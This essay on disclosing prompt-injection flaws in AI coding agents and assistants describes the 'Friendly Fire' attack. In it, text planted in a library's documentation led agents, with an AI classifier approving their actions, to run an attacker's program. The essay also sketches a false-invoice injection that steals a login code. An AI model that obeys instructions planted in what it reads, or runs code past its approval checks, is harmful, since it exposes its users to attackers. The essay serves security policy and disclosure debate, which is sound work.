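On 8 July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published Friendly Fire, an attack on coding agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* credits the attack to Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov. They asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to check a downloaded software library for security problems, a use that both companies promote. Text planted in the library's documentation led the agents to run a program supplied by the attacker. Both agents were in modes where an AI classifier, rather than a person, approves most actions.

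According to AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, the attack fell outside the scope of both companies' disclosure policies. Khlaaf and Milanov contacted the companies anyway and offered to help verify the attack. The brief doesn't date these messages, so outsiders can't tell how much time the companies had before publication. Khlaaf and Milanov chose to publish quickly rather than run further experiments so that users could protect themselves sooner.

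They published the files needed to repeat the attack but replaced the harmful program with a harmless one, and offered the original to AI labs and researchers on request. This safeguard is weaker than it seems because many criminals already have malicious programs. The harder problem is persuading an agent to run one, and the published text shows how.

The brief's best argument for publishing is that users could protect themselves without waiting for a fix. The AI Now Institute believes that nobody can fix such flaws in the model itself, and advises against letting any agent that can run arbitrary code read untrusted material. A company could follow that advice the same day, although it would give up much of what makes a coding agent useful. The attack worked unchanged on four models from two companies, so a private report to only one company would have left the other's users exposed. But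 neither argument required publishing the working attack text on the first day. A warning with the technical details held back for a week would have given users the same advice and the companies some time to respond.

Khlaaf and Milanov say they repeated the attack successfully many times, but they give no success rate. Without one, neither company can use a repeat of the test to show that a later change has made the attack less likely to work.

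### Legal protection and legal duties

Testing a hosted agent can break its provider's terms of service, which may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. Many researchers therefore want a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its products in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI but only 18% of the others. Roughly one in five of all 264 companies, including those with no reporting channel, offered this protection. Companies that mention AI tend to have more complete policies in general, so the difference doesn't show that AI flaws prompted them to protect researchers.

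A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, and a test of the false invoice could involve four: the assistant's developer, the company that supplies its model, the email service and the provider that sends the login code. The researcher can reduce the risk by using only test accounts and fictitious data. The law itself offers a little protection. Longpre and colleagues note that US copyright rules allow limited research on systems with technical locks, which the law otherwise forbids people to break.

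Companies also have legal duties. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software products to notify the authorities of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, it will also require them to have a coordinated disclosure process. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a separate provision, Article 73, covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems.

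A researcher's demonstration in test mailboxes would not by itself trigger these reporting duties, because no criminal has used the flaw and nobody has been harmed. It is less clear whether the duties would apply if a criminal sent the false invoice to real users. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the answer may depend on whether the assistant is a product that customers install or purely an online service, and on whether a rented model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions counts as a vulnerability in the product that uses it. Under the AI Act, a stolen login code may fall well short of a serious incident, which covers such things as deaths and serious property damage. FLARE-AI's reports aren't in the form that regulators require, so a company that receives one has to work out for itself whether it must notify anyone.
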